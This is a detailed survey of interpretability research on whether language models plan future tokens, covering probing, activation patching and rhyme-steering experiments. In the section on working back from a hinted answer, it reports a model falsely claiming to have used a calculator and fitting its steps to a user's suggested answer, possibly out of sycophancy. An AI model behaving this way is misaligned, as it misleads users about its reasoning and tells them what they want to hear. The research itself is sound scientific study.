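The experiments covered the chat and base versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To keep the probes from just reading the next word, stories that named the animal in the first two words and responses that opened with the answer were excluded. The probes beat chance on all six properties, and still did so on prompts from a different dataset. In a further test with models of up to 72 billion parameters, probes did better on larger models within a family, but not across families. The probes also predicted response length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

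Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans its response whenever a probe predicts a property of that response better than a trivial baseline. They leave open whether the representations they found influence the response.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's next paragraph from the model's activations at the line break before it. In one method, they copied those activations into a run of the same model with an otherwise blank context and had it generate text. In the other, they used a linear map to convert the activations into a vector that a separate decoder turns into a passage of text.

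As a baseline, the model wrote its own version after seeing only the first few tokens of the real paragraph. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, the linear reader scored 0.55 and the blank-context reader 0.43. The model scored 0.20 with no tokens revealed, 0.50 with five, and 0.82 with its full context. The linear reader identified the right general subject area 76% of the time but recovered moderately detailed content only 3% of the time, compared with 43% and 15% for the blank-context reader. Outlines of whole documents were harder to decode. The reader matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases and recovered even minimal detail in only 24%.

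Five tokens often reveal a paragraph's topic but not what the paragraph will say about it, so these readers seem to have recovered mainly topics. In a second model, Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues tracked when the next topic became readable. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity between the decoded text and the second paragraph was 0.12 before the line break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is relatively myopic and mostly represents the paragraph it is about to write.

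### Horizon and unchosen continuations

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures the mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) between summaries of a model's activations before it produces any output and its states at later steps. On text generated from a formal grammar, the mutual information drops quickly for later steps, but on path-finding problems it stays high and can be highest for a step beyond the first.

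The same study tests whether the model represents alternatives it rejects, as search would require. On path-finding problems with more than one correct continuation, it compares how much information the early activations contain about the correct branch the model did not take with how much they contain about an unrelated decoy. A ratio of 1 would mean they contained equal amounts. For a model trained in the usual way to predict one token at a time, the ratio was 7.60 on short problems and 1.45 on long ones, and accuracy was 0.92 and 0.60 respectively. A model trained to predict several tokens at once had a ratio of 1.82 and an accuracy of 0.85 on the long problems.

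The activations therefore contain information about the branch the model did not take, which search would require. However, mutual information cannot show whether the model compared the branches before taking one.

### Information stored for later and information useful now

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways an activation could come to contain information about later text, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token, and does so because it will help at a later position. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the result happens to be useful later too.

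Training could produce either one. Let ℓⱼ be the model's error at position j and θᵢ the weights as used at position i. Ordinary training adjusts the weights by the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the current position. The terms with j > i encourage pre-caching, because they change what the model computes at position i to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained models without the j > i terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training has never shaped those activations for later use. The difference in error between a myopic model and an ordinary one therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

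The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. The model reads random numbers x₁, x₂, and so on. At most positions it only has to return the current number, but with probability p it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine when its number arrives is easier than computing ten at once. Even at p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that a given sine will never be needed, the ordinary model learned to compute the sines in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

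The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a model with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design from scratch, and its error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not look back at earlier positions had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of looking back, which suggests that breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit. They also tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million upwards. However, they started the Pythia runs from weights that had already been through ordinary training, and the largest of these models is smaller than all but one of those Dong and colleagues probed.

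Decoding can't distinguish information a model computes specifically for later tokens from breadcrumbs, which it computes for the next token but which also help predict later ones. At the line break in the ParaScopes experiments, for example, the model needs the next paragraph's topic to choose that paragraph's first word, so a topic decoded there could be a breadcrumb.

Pre-caching also differs from planning. A model can store a sine for a later calculation without representing any future output. Conversely, a plan may be useful immediately. When Qwen-3, the family of open models that Hanna and Ameisen studied, represents "accountant" before writing "an", the representation helps to predict "an", so myopic training could in principle produce it.

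### Why decodable does not mean used

In Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, the probe can compute the future number itself. After the model reads 6, its activations represent 6, and a probe trained to predict the number five places ahead can learn to add 10. It will correctly predict 16 every time, although the model has not represented 16.

Something similar can happen with text. When Pal and colleagues applied their reader to "Marty McFly from", it produced "Back to the Future". A learned association between the character and the film would explain this. Dong and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely token, so the prompt alone determined the response. A powerful enough reader could therefore recover the response from the prompt's text by imitating the model. Dong and colleagues kept their probes small, and performance stopped improving at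 128 hidden units or fewer. But a small probe can still pick up facts about the prompt that help predict the response. A hard exam question makes a wrong answer more likely, and a broad question tends to get a long answer. A useful control would be a probe of the same size that reads only the text. If it did as well, the result would reflect the prompts rather than the model.

Even when the information comes from the model, the model may not use it, as the earlier study of probes on random noise showed. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Dong and colleagues' story task. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduces an animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with F1 scores (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama-3-8B, close to the original result. The scores for Qwen-3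 models varied, and several were below 0.5.

They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the first prompt's activations at the last token with those from the second, in every layer at once. This replaced whatever the probe had read there. If the model relied on this information to choose the animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the original animal did not change.

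The patch does not rule out a plan, because the first story sentence was still in the prompt. The model could have worked out the animal again from there, or it could have represented its choice at several positions. Hanna and Ameisen note that the patch worked better on Llama-3-8B, the only model from the original study that they tested, and that a strong effect might require changing several features. But they also doubt that the models planned because of how the continuations were written. In one, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage. The words before "fox" would fit many other animals, so the sentence gives no sign of backward planning.

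Researchers have also found probes that read an upcoming rhyme from activations whose alteration leaves the rhyme unchanged.

### What decoding can establish

Pochinkov and colleagues defend a practical definition under which a model plans at the scale of a paragraph if information about that paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it. This lets them test for planning without settling what mechanism is involved or whether the model plans in a human sense. They acknowledge that a complex probe might detect a plan that isn't there, and that a failed probe doesn't show that there is no plan.

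But on this definition, the model that counts in twos is planning, so "planning" becomes another name for predictability. The results are more useful as findings about when information becomes available. The sharp rise at the line break in Gemma-2-9B is hard to reconcile with the model holding a detailed version of the next paragraph while it writes the current one, although the reader might have failed to detect that version. Forecasts are also useful even if the model doesn't use the information. Dong and colleagues suggest predicting response length to allocate computing resources, and detecting likely errors early enough to stop or correct the response.

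Decoding a future output from activations is better evidence that the model computed it when the probe could not have computed it itself. Wu and colleagues designed their number task to meet this condition. The correlation between x and sin(10x) is almost zero, so a linear probe with access only to x could not produce the sine. Their probe recovered it from the first layer's output, so the model must have computed it. Natural text rarely allows such a clean separation between the model's computation and the probe's, but researchers can approach it by using simple probes and comparing them with predictors that see only the text.

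Transplanting an activation into another run gives stronger evidence than a probe does. If the model writes about monster trucks after receiving the activation in a blank context, its later computations can use the information in that activation. They may not have used it in the original run, where they could also draw on the prompt.

Decoding is also a sensible way to find where to intervene. Pochinkov and colleagues found that layers about 60% to 80% of the way through the network had the most influence on the next paragraph, which narrows the search for a planning site. Jenner and colleagues combined a probe for a move two turns ahead with interventions on a chess network. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers could do the same in language models by training a probe to find a planned word or rhyme, then changing the activations along the direction it finds. But they say that each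 new task needs new probes, and that probes reveal less than a graph of features does about the steps between the plan and the output.

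## The rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In their study of the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues went beyond decoding by changing the model's representation of a future word and checking whether the line changed too.

The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line that ends in "grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku, picking the most likely token at each step, added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". That line had to rhyme with the first and make sense after it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. They expected to find parallel paths leading to the last word, one making sure it rhymed and one making sure it made sense.

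### From a sound to a word

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace the attribution graph backwards from the output "rabbit". An important group of features was active on the line break, before the second line began.

Features active over "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et". These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", two words that would fit. The features for those words then feed another group, active at the end of the second line, that the researchers labelled "say rabbit" and that raises the score of the token "rabbit". The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, which matches "grab".

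The same method sometimes reveals improvisation. In another experiment, the prompt asked the model to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". The model wrote "BOMB", but the graph showed no representation of the whole word. Separate paths from the individual words had raised the scores of the individual letters. The model also gave a probability of about 10% to misspellings such as "BOMBO", which makes sense if nothing had fixed the word in advance.

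### Changing the word at the line break

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues intervened at the line break, suppressing the model's features for the planned words and the rhyme and injecting features for other words and rhymes. These changes strongly affected the probabilities of the final word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green" that made sense but no longer rhymed.

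The "green" feature came from a different poem. It is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when the word is misspelled, so it isn't a special planning feature. An ordinary representation of a word seems to work as a plan when it is active at the line break.

They then repeated the intervention at each token in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features, adding the "green" feature, and measuring the probabilities of the last word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. Suppression was expected to matter only there, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are not active elsewhere. But if the "green" feature simply raised the score of "green" wherever it was active, adding it just before the last word should have made the model write "green". It didn't, so later positions probably get the planned word from the line break.

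Improvisation predicts the opposite pattern. However, in the standard version of these experiments, the researchers hold the attention patterns at the values they had before the intervention. The test therefore shows which positions the model attended to for the word on this prompt, and it might attend to different ones on another.

### Writing towards the word

To rule out a learned association, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for a word in the middle of the line, "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained the same "rabbit" features at the line break, and they activated features that usually come before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the comparison disappeared too.

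The researchers also had the model regenerate the whole second line under each intervention, taking 500 samples to estimate how often each final word appeared. The new lines differed in structure as well as in their last word.

Finally, the researchers tested the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, using the features for "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, or about 35 of 50 attempts if each word was tried in every poem. The rate without injection must be close to zero, since few couplets on other subjects end in "rabbit".

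One poem began with boxes of books, and the model's own second line ended in "a bibliophile's might". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". Stories don't normally make pages hop, so the earlier words seem to be there because of "rabbit". Another poem opened with moonlight, and with "green" injected, the model placed the light "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

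In most cases the injected word "rabbit" came at the end of the line, where the rhyme would go, so the model seems to have treated it as the line's ending. If the injection had only changed the topic, "rabbit" could have appeared anywhere in the line. The change of topic may still explain some of the earlier words, such as a mention of hopping, and the two effects are hard to separate in a single line.

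Some lines set up their endings poorly. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the "green" version of the line was "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would have fitted. One line that the researchers list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". This suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's definition because that definition allows a plan to be for a concept.

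On the carrot couplet, the model meets both conditions, forward and backward planning. The injection results also meet a stricter requirement, because the line adapted when the researchers substituted a new target. They didn't run a detour test, which would force an unexpected word into the line.

### Working back from a hinted answer

In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues compared three calculations. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and its graph showed that it really did work from the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third, it started from an answer and chose steps to fit.

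The third case used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so a final answer of 4 requires a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8, which is what the model wrote. In the graph, that value depended on the "4" in the hint and the "5" the model was about to multiply by. These led to features for dividing by 5, and then to a feature group that turns 4 and 5 into 0.8.

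The answer 0.8 alone would have been poor evidence, because the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755. The interventions are more convincing. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, the model consistently produced a chain of steps that ended at the new answer. Changing the hint made no such difference in the square-root problem, where the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

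This case passes the test of swapping the target, since the step before the target changes to suit the new one. It also fits the belief criterion from animal psychology better than the couplet does, because the model's choice of 0.8 depends on both the outcome and a representation of how the present step leads there, which is the multiplication by 5. The couplet experiments show that "rabbit" shapes the earlier words, but they don't isolate what the model represents about how those words lead to "rabbit".

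The model may just have learned a rule, "divide the suggested answer by the next multiplier", but such a rule still uses a represented outcome to choose the present step, so it isn't a stored heuristic in the sense used here. The more serious difference from the couplet is that the user supplied the target. Nainani and colleagues would label a case like this "can't say", because the target already appears in the prompt. The experiment shows that the model can work backwards from an answer, but not that it can come up with one to work towards.

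It also leaves open why the model used the hint when it could have guessed as it did in the second case. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, are involved, but their graphs don't show why attention goes to the hint.

### Two candidates, but perhaps no comparison

Lindsey and colleagues write that the model was "considering multiple alternatives" for the rhyme. Representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit" instead.

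Search would also require the model to evaluate its options by an objective. The strength of each candidate's features works a little like a score, since weakening the "rabbit" features led the model to use "habit" instead. But that strength may measure only how closely each word is associated with the prompt. The word "carrot" would then favour "rabbit", and the stronger candidate would shape the line. The model could do this without working out what line each word would allow, or how good that line would be.

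The "green" result fits this simpler account. A process that checked candidates against the rhyme should have rejected "green", but the model wrote a line towards it anyway. Perhaps the model doesn't check candidates after they become active, or perhaps it does and the injection was strong enough to override the check.

The graphs can't settle whether the model compares the words. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The model correctly answers "B", so something in it must distinguish 1945 from the other dates. But the graph mostly leads from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer, because the choice depends on attention, which the graph holds fixed. Further experiments found features for the correct answer that the graph had not shown. A comparison between "rabbit" and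 "habit" could be missing for the same reason. A rejected word could also be missing because the graphs show only active features, and the model may have suppressed that word completely.

Lindsey and colleagues also describe the model as using goal representations "to select for goal-maximizing behavior". The experiments support the weaker claim that a represented target shapes the steps leading up to it. Neither the couplet nor the calculation shows that the model prefers the steps that serve the target best, which maximizing would require.

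Even the weaker mechanism may not extend to larger plans. Lindsey and colleagues point out that separate features can represent separate rhyme words, but a complex plan can't correspond to a single feature from a fixed list. Features would presumably have to combine to represent such a plan, and the researchers don't know how they would do so.

### How far the evidence reaches

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduces the MLP outputs with a normalized error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the smaller 18-layer model. A graph can therefore match the model's output on a prompt and still miss part of the mechanism that produced it.

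The cross-layer design can also shorten a chain of steps. On a prompt about the capitals of Croatia and Denmark, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path through seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. The path from sound to candidate to final word may therefore leave out some steps.

Feature names can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they named features from sample passages alone in their study of how the model adds two-digit numbers. They could correct them because they could check each feature on every sum. No one can check a "rabbit" feature on every possible text, although its effects on the lines the model writes support the name.

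The interventions avoid some of these problems because the researchers perform them on the original model, but they often have to be strong. To change an output, the researchers usually set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, since setting it to zero has too little effect. When they inject a feature, they often use a much higher value than it normally reaches. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that strong interventions are necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Such interventions don't show how much of an ordinary line the planned word determines.

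Ameisen and colleagues also describe trying interventions over different ranges of layers and reporting the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because if the graph shows a direct link from one feature to another, suppressing the first with attention fixed will almost certainly weaken the second. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes. By that standard, the rewritten lines are better evidence of planning than any link in the graph.

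How often the model plans is much less certain, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a word that the researchers put at the line break, including in poems where it might not have put one there itself, so it doesn't show how often the model plans on its own.

The couplet is also a selected success, from a method that gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. The researchers named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, which limits their freedom to fit the story to the results, but they didn't preregister their hypotheses. They had also expected the model to improvise, so it is less likely that they found a plan because they were looking for one. Checking many more prompts would be slow. Anthropic estimates that understanding the circuits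 takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe the study as qualitative and propose simpler techniques that can apply to many models. Researchers on a follow-up study objected, on their project page at the research funding site Manifund, that Anthropic had offered a single piece of evidence from a single prompt. This objection is too harsh because it leaves out the 25 poems, but the detailed account of how the "rabbit" features shape the words before the rhyme does come from one couplet. Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in open models given rhyming couplets. These models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

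## Rhyme and grammar experiments on open language models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the rhyme experiment on it. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, however, and since August 2025 several groups have run similar experiments on Google's Gemma models, Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models. (The names usually include the size, so Gemma-2-2B has about 2 billion parameters.)

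Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet and concluded that it improvised. Other groups found planning on one task but not another, or found a planning site in only one model, a large one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where the researchers intervened and whether they checked that the words before the target changed to fit it.

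### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on a much simpler task than poetry. (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study.) They assembled 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The answer takes "a" in 353 of them and "an" in 105. Each prompt gives a solved example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", then an unsolved one, such as "Someone who handles financial records is".

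Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never wrote "an". The 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model was right on more than 80% of the "an" cases.

In a second task, the prompt says that there were 5 dogs but 4 left, and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are". When the researchers supplied the right verb, every model gave the right number. The smaller models also gave it after the wrong verb, for example "there are 1 dog". This suggests that they failed because they didn't use the number to choose the verb, even though they could work it out.

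The 14B and 32B models reacted differently to a wrong verb. When the researchers supplied "is" even though several animals were left, these models tended to write "1". This resembles a detour test in which the model gives up its target once the route to it is blocked. But a strong preference for making the number agree with the verb would have the same effect.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning features that were active on the last word of the prompt, "is". A feature qualified if it raised the score of the upcoming noun, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten passages that activated the feature most. They set these features to zero on prompts the model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong. Zeroing lowered the probability of the correct article and boosting raised it, but almost only when the correct article was "an". Boosting random features did not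 help. The model probably defaults to "a" and needs the noun only to override that default.

Boosting also worked on the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to have a weak version of the same mechanism. These models had far fewer active planning features when they failed on an "an" prompt than when they succeeded, so they seem to fail because they often don't represent the noun in time.

### Ruling out a direct push on the next word

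These results have an explanation that involves no planning. At its last step, a transformer scores each token by multiplying its final internal state h with a vector u for that token. A feature with direction d and strength z adds zd to h, so, leaving aside a rescaling step, it changes the score of "an" by

z (u_an · d).

If this number is positive for "accountant", boosting the feature makes "an" more likely without involving any other part of the model. Together with a mechanism that makes both "a" and "an" more likely wherever an article belongs, this effect would produce the observed behavior.

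Hanna and Ameisen's test with all the other features held fixed counts against this explanation. With only the direct push left, zeroing the planning features did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. In a separate check, steering with the planning features often made the models write the noun but seldom an article, which would be surprising if the features pushed directly on the article.

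The ability doesn't carry over to every similar task. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. The few planning features the researchers found respond to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, on tasks common enough in training to make planning worthwhile.

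Maar and colleagues found a similar effect with a simpler method and more models. They used pairs of nouns, such as "elephant" and "whale", and questions that suggest one or the other. For each pair, they averaged the model's activations over the questions for each noun, took the difference, and added it at the question mark of a new question. In all 23 models, steering from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a" made the model use "a" more often and "an" less often before it produced the noun. However, the questions that suggest "elephant" also suggest "an", so the averaged difference may represent the article as well as the noun. Maar and colleagues don't report a test like the one with frozen features, so their result is weaker evidence that the noun determines the article.

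### Planning a few tokens ahead in code

Nainani and colleagues applied their two tests, future-token encoding and precursor influence, to 60 programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves correctly. They found that the model switches between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next.

In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python numbers elements from 0, so the correct sorting rule contains a "1". A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma that introduces this rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket without writing "1" and fail the problem's tests. In another problem, the model had to build the largest number from a list of digits. It originally began by sorting the digits, but when a feature for "sort" was suppressed, it began with "max_num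 =" instead.

These examples pass both tests, but a learned association could explain the first. Sorting by the second element is a standard phrase in Python, so the word "sorted" alone might trigger both the comma and the "1". The third example is less convincing. The model wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers that contains the factor (n + 2), and the researchers traced the "2" to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the problem statement. Attention draws only on the current and earlier words, so if the statement has the usual form, "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the feature was computed before the model had processed which number to compute. Suppressing the feature may have changed the code for a reason unrelated to a plan for "2".

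The researchers also tested the base model, which had not been instruction-tuned. It solved the problems that the tuned model solved by improvising but did worse on those that involved planning. They conclude that instruction tuning improves a planning ability the base model already has.

### Whether the line adapts to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues steered rhymes in the same way as nouns. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and computed

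v = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

from 85 of them, keeping 20 for testing. They added v at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Given a line that ends in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering on the last word worked in every model, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes.

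On its own, this doesn't show planning, because changing the activation over "wing" in an early layer is close to changing the word in the prompt. A model that improvises would also rhyme with the new word, because it would use the changed activation when producing the last word of the second line.

The stronger evidence comes from a regeneration test. The researchers took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model finish it again. If the earlier words had been chosen to lead to "trick", the model should produce a word with that rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line in its input. All the models did. Lines written under steering scored about as well for their new rhyme as ordinary lines did for theirs.

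Two things could raise these scores without planning. First, poems whose first line ends in "night" are often about darkness, which makes "light" a likely ending anyway, and the averaged vectors could also carry such a topic. Second, a model that writes until a rhyming word happens to fit, then stops, will end its lines where such a word is likely. Chance here means the average rate of the other rhyme families, so it is easy to beat.

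Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and got a mostly negative result. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the Qwen-3 models complete them. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if only the vowels had to match. Attribution graphs show that the larger models write most of the second line with little reference to the rhyme. Near the end, features for being close to the end of a line become active and direct attention to the end of the first line, which brings the sound features forward. When Hanna and Ameisen activated these features too early, models larger than 0.6B rhymed more than two tokens early.

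The test for planning suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% for matching vowels. This meets the paper's definition of forward planning. The words in the middle of the line also changed.

However, the changed words did not clearly suit the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been written to fit that rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often from that line, but it did so equally often from both. When the model finished the steered line without steering, it returned to the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the new words did little to rule that rhyme out.

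The two groups measured different things. In the regeneration test, only the second line can indicate the rhyme, so the test can detect even a slight bias towards it. In the Qwen-3 test, the steering already supplies the rhyme, so the second line affects the result only if it adds something more. A line with a slight bias towards its ending could therefore pass the regeneration test and fail the Qwen-3 test. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the groups' different results.

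Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning for short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for saying "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They used features like this to steer the models on 100 neutral children's stories. The larger models more often built a phrase leading to the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream", but few outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted to it. The effect depended heavily on the steering strength.

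Nainani and colleagues found no feature in Gemma-2-2B that passed both their tests on the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features that produced "habit" responded partly to sounds and partly to words about compulsion, such as "must" and "had to grab", and they affected the output only when the model was about to write "habit". A model that chooses its rhyme at the end can therefore write a couplet much like Haiku's.

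### Rhyme information that the model does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text a model stores the rhyme while it writes the second line. They studied 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

The experiments began with probes trained to predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break. On ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. On couplets, where the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break, probes did much better. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break also did better than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model.

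Next they patched activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They replaced the activations at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the word from the other prompt. The table gives the results for the larger models when they patched every layer at once. Each figure is based on 100 generated lines.

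| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model whose output followed the patched line break. In tests that patched one layer at a time, the effect at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30 while the effect at the line break rose, peaking at 0.63 at layer 33. That peak is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78), and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Steering with averaged vectors, which used far more data, gave the same pattern.

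Ma and Rui then looked for the components that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head reads from its own pattern of positions. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 read almost entirely from the last word, and the researchers tested these along with others that read from it less strongly. They first ran the original prompt with only the last word's activation replaced and recorded what the heads wrote at the line break. Then they ran the original prompt unchanged and inserted only those recorded outputs. Five heads were enough to produce the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

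In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the rhyme at the line break, but changing the activations there doesn't change the rhyme. Ma and Rui suggest this may be because attention collects the information at the line break but no later step reads it. But the last word still carried the old rhyme during the patch, so the models may use both positions and follow the last word when the two conflict. Blocking the last word and leaving the line break intact would show whether the line break can support a rhyme by itself.

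Maar and colleagues ran this kind of test on Gemma-3-27B. The model rhymed badly when they blocked attention to both positions, but still rhymed well when they blocked either one alone. Steering at the line break also clearly worked in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, so Gemma-3-27B isn't the only open model with a planning site there. In Gemma-2-9B, two heads in layers 30 and 31 read from both positions throughout the second line but mostly affect the output near the end of that line. In four couplets, inserting the steered outputs of just these heads recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect on the choice between two continuations.

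A planning site at the line break also doesn't establish backward planning. Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme at the end of the line, and their prompts already included the first three words of the second line. The line break in Gemma-3-27B might hold only the sound to be matched, which the model would use to look up a rhyming word at the end of the line. That would be less planning than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose candidate words affected words in the middle of the line.

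### Small models and the position next to the output

An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026), claimed to reproduce the Haiku result on small models, but the claim turned out to rest on a different effect. The paper uses "prolepsis" for an early commitment that no later layer corrects. Its prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose last line stops just before the rhyme, at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words ending in "out" and added one for "around", intervening at each token in turn. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening at the last token raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, while intervening at any other token didn't change it.

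In Haiku, the intervention worked at the line break, several words before the rhyme. Here it worked at the token just before the rhyme, where directly raising the next word's probability is enough and the model has no words left in which to prepare. The paper also compared success rates that measure different things. Haiku's 70% is the share of attempts in which a whole line ended in the injected word, while the small models' figures are the highest probability of a single next token.

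Jacopin corrected the paper in July. According to a note in the new version, the intervention works at the last token of the prompt and has no effect at the line break. Jacopin also limits the claim that only transcoder features can reveal planning to a comparison with the six other methods tested, since steering with averaged vectors does change rhymes. The paper's suggestion that models need more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme is based on two models, and Jacopin calls it a hypothesis in the note.

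Jacopin's follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), tested the effect more strictly on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effect at the last token, where they raised the probability of their own words. The position of the spike is therefore a general property of steering, although the rhyme features had much larger effects in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The rhyme features that the intervention was meant to suppress weren't active at that position, so the intervention only added and subtracted directions.

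In the next experiment, the prompt stopped at the line break, and the model had to write the whole last line. Steering at the line break had a strong but brief effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

Steering increased the number of lines ending in the new rhyme family only when the count included lines that repeated the injected word. Of the 720 lines, 38 ended in that family with steering, compared with 21 without. When Jacopin counted only lines in which the injected word didn't appear before the end, the figures were 4 and 20.

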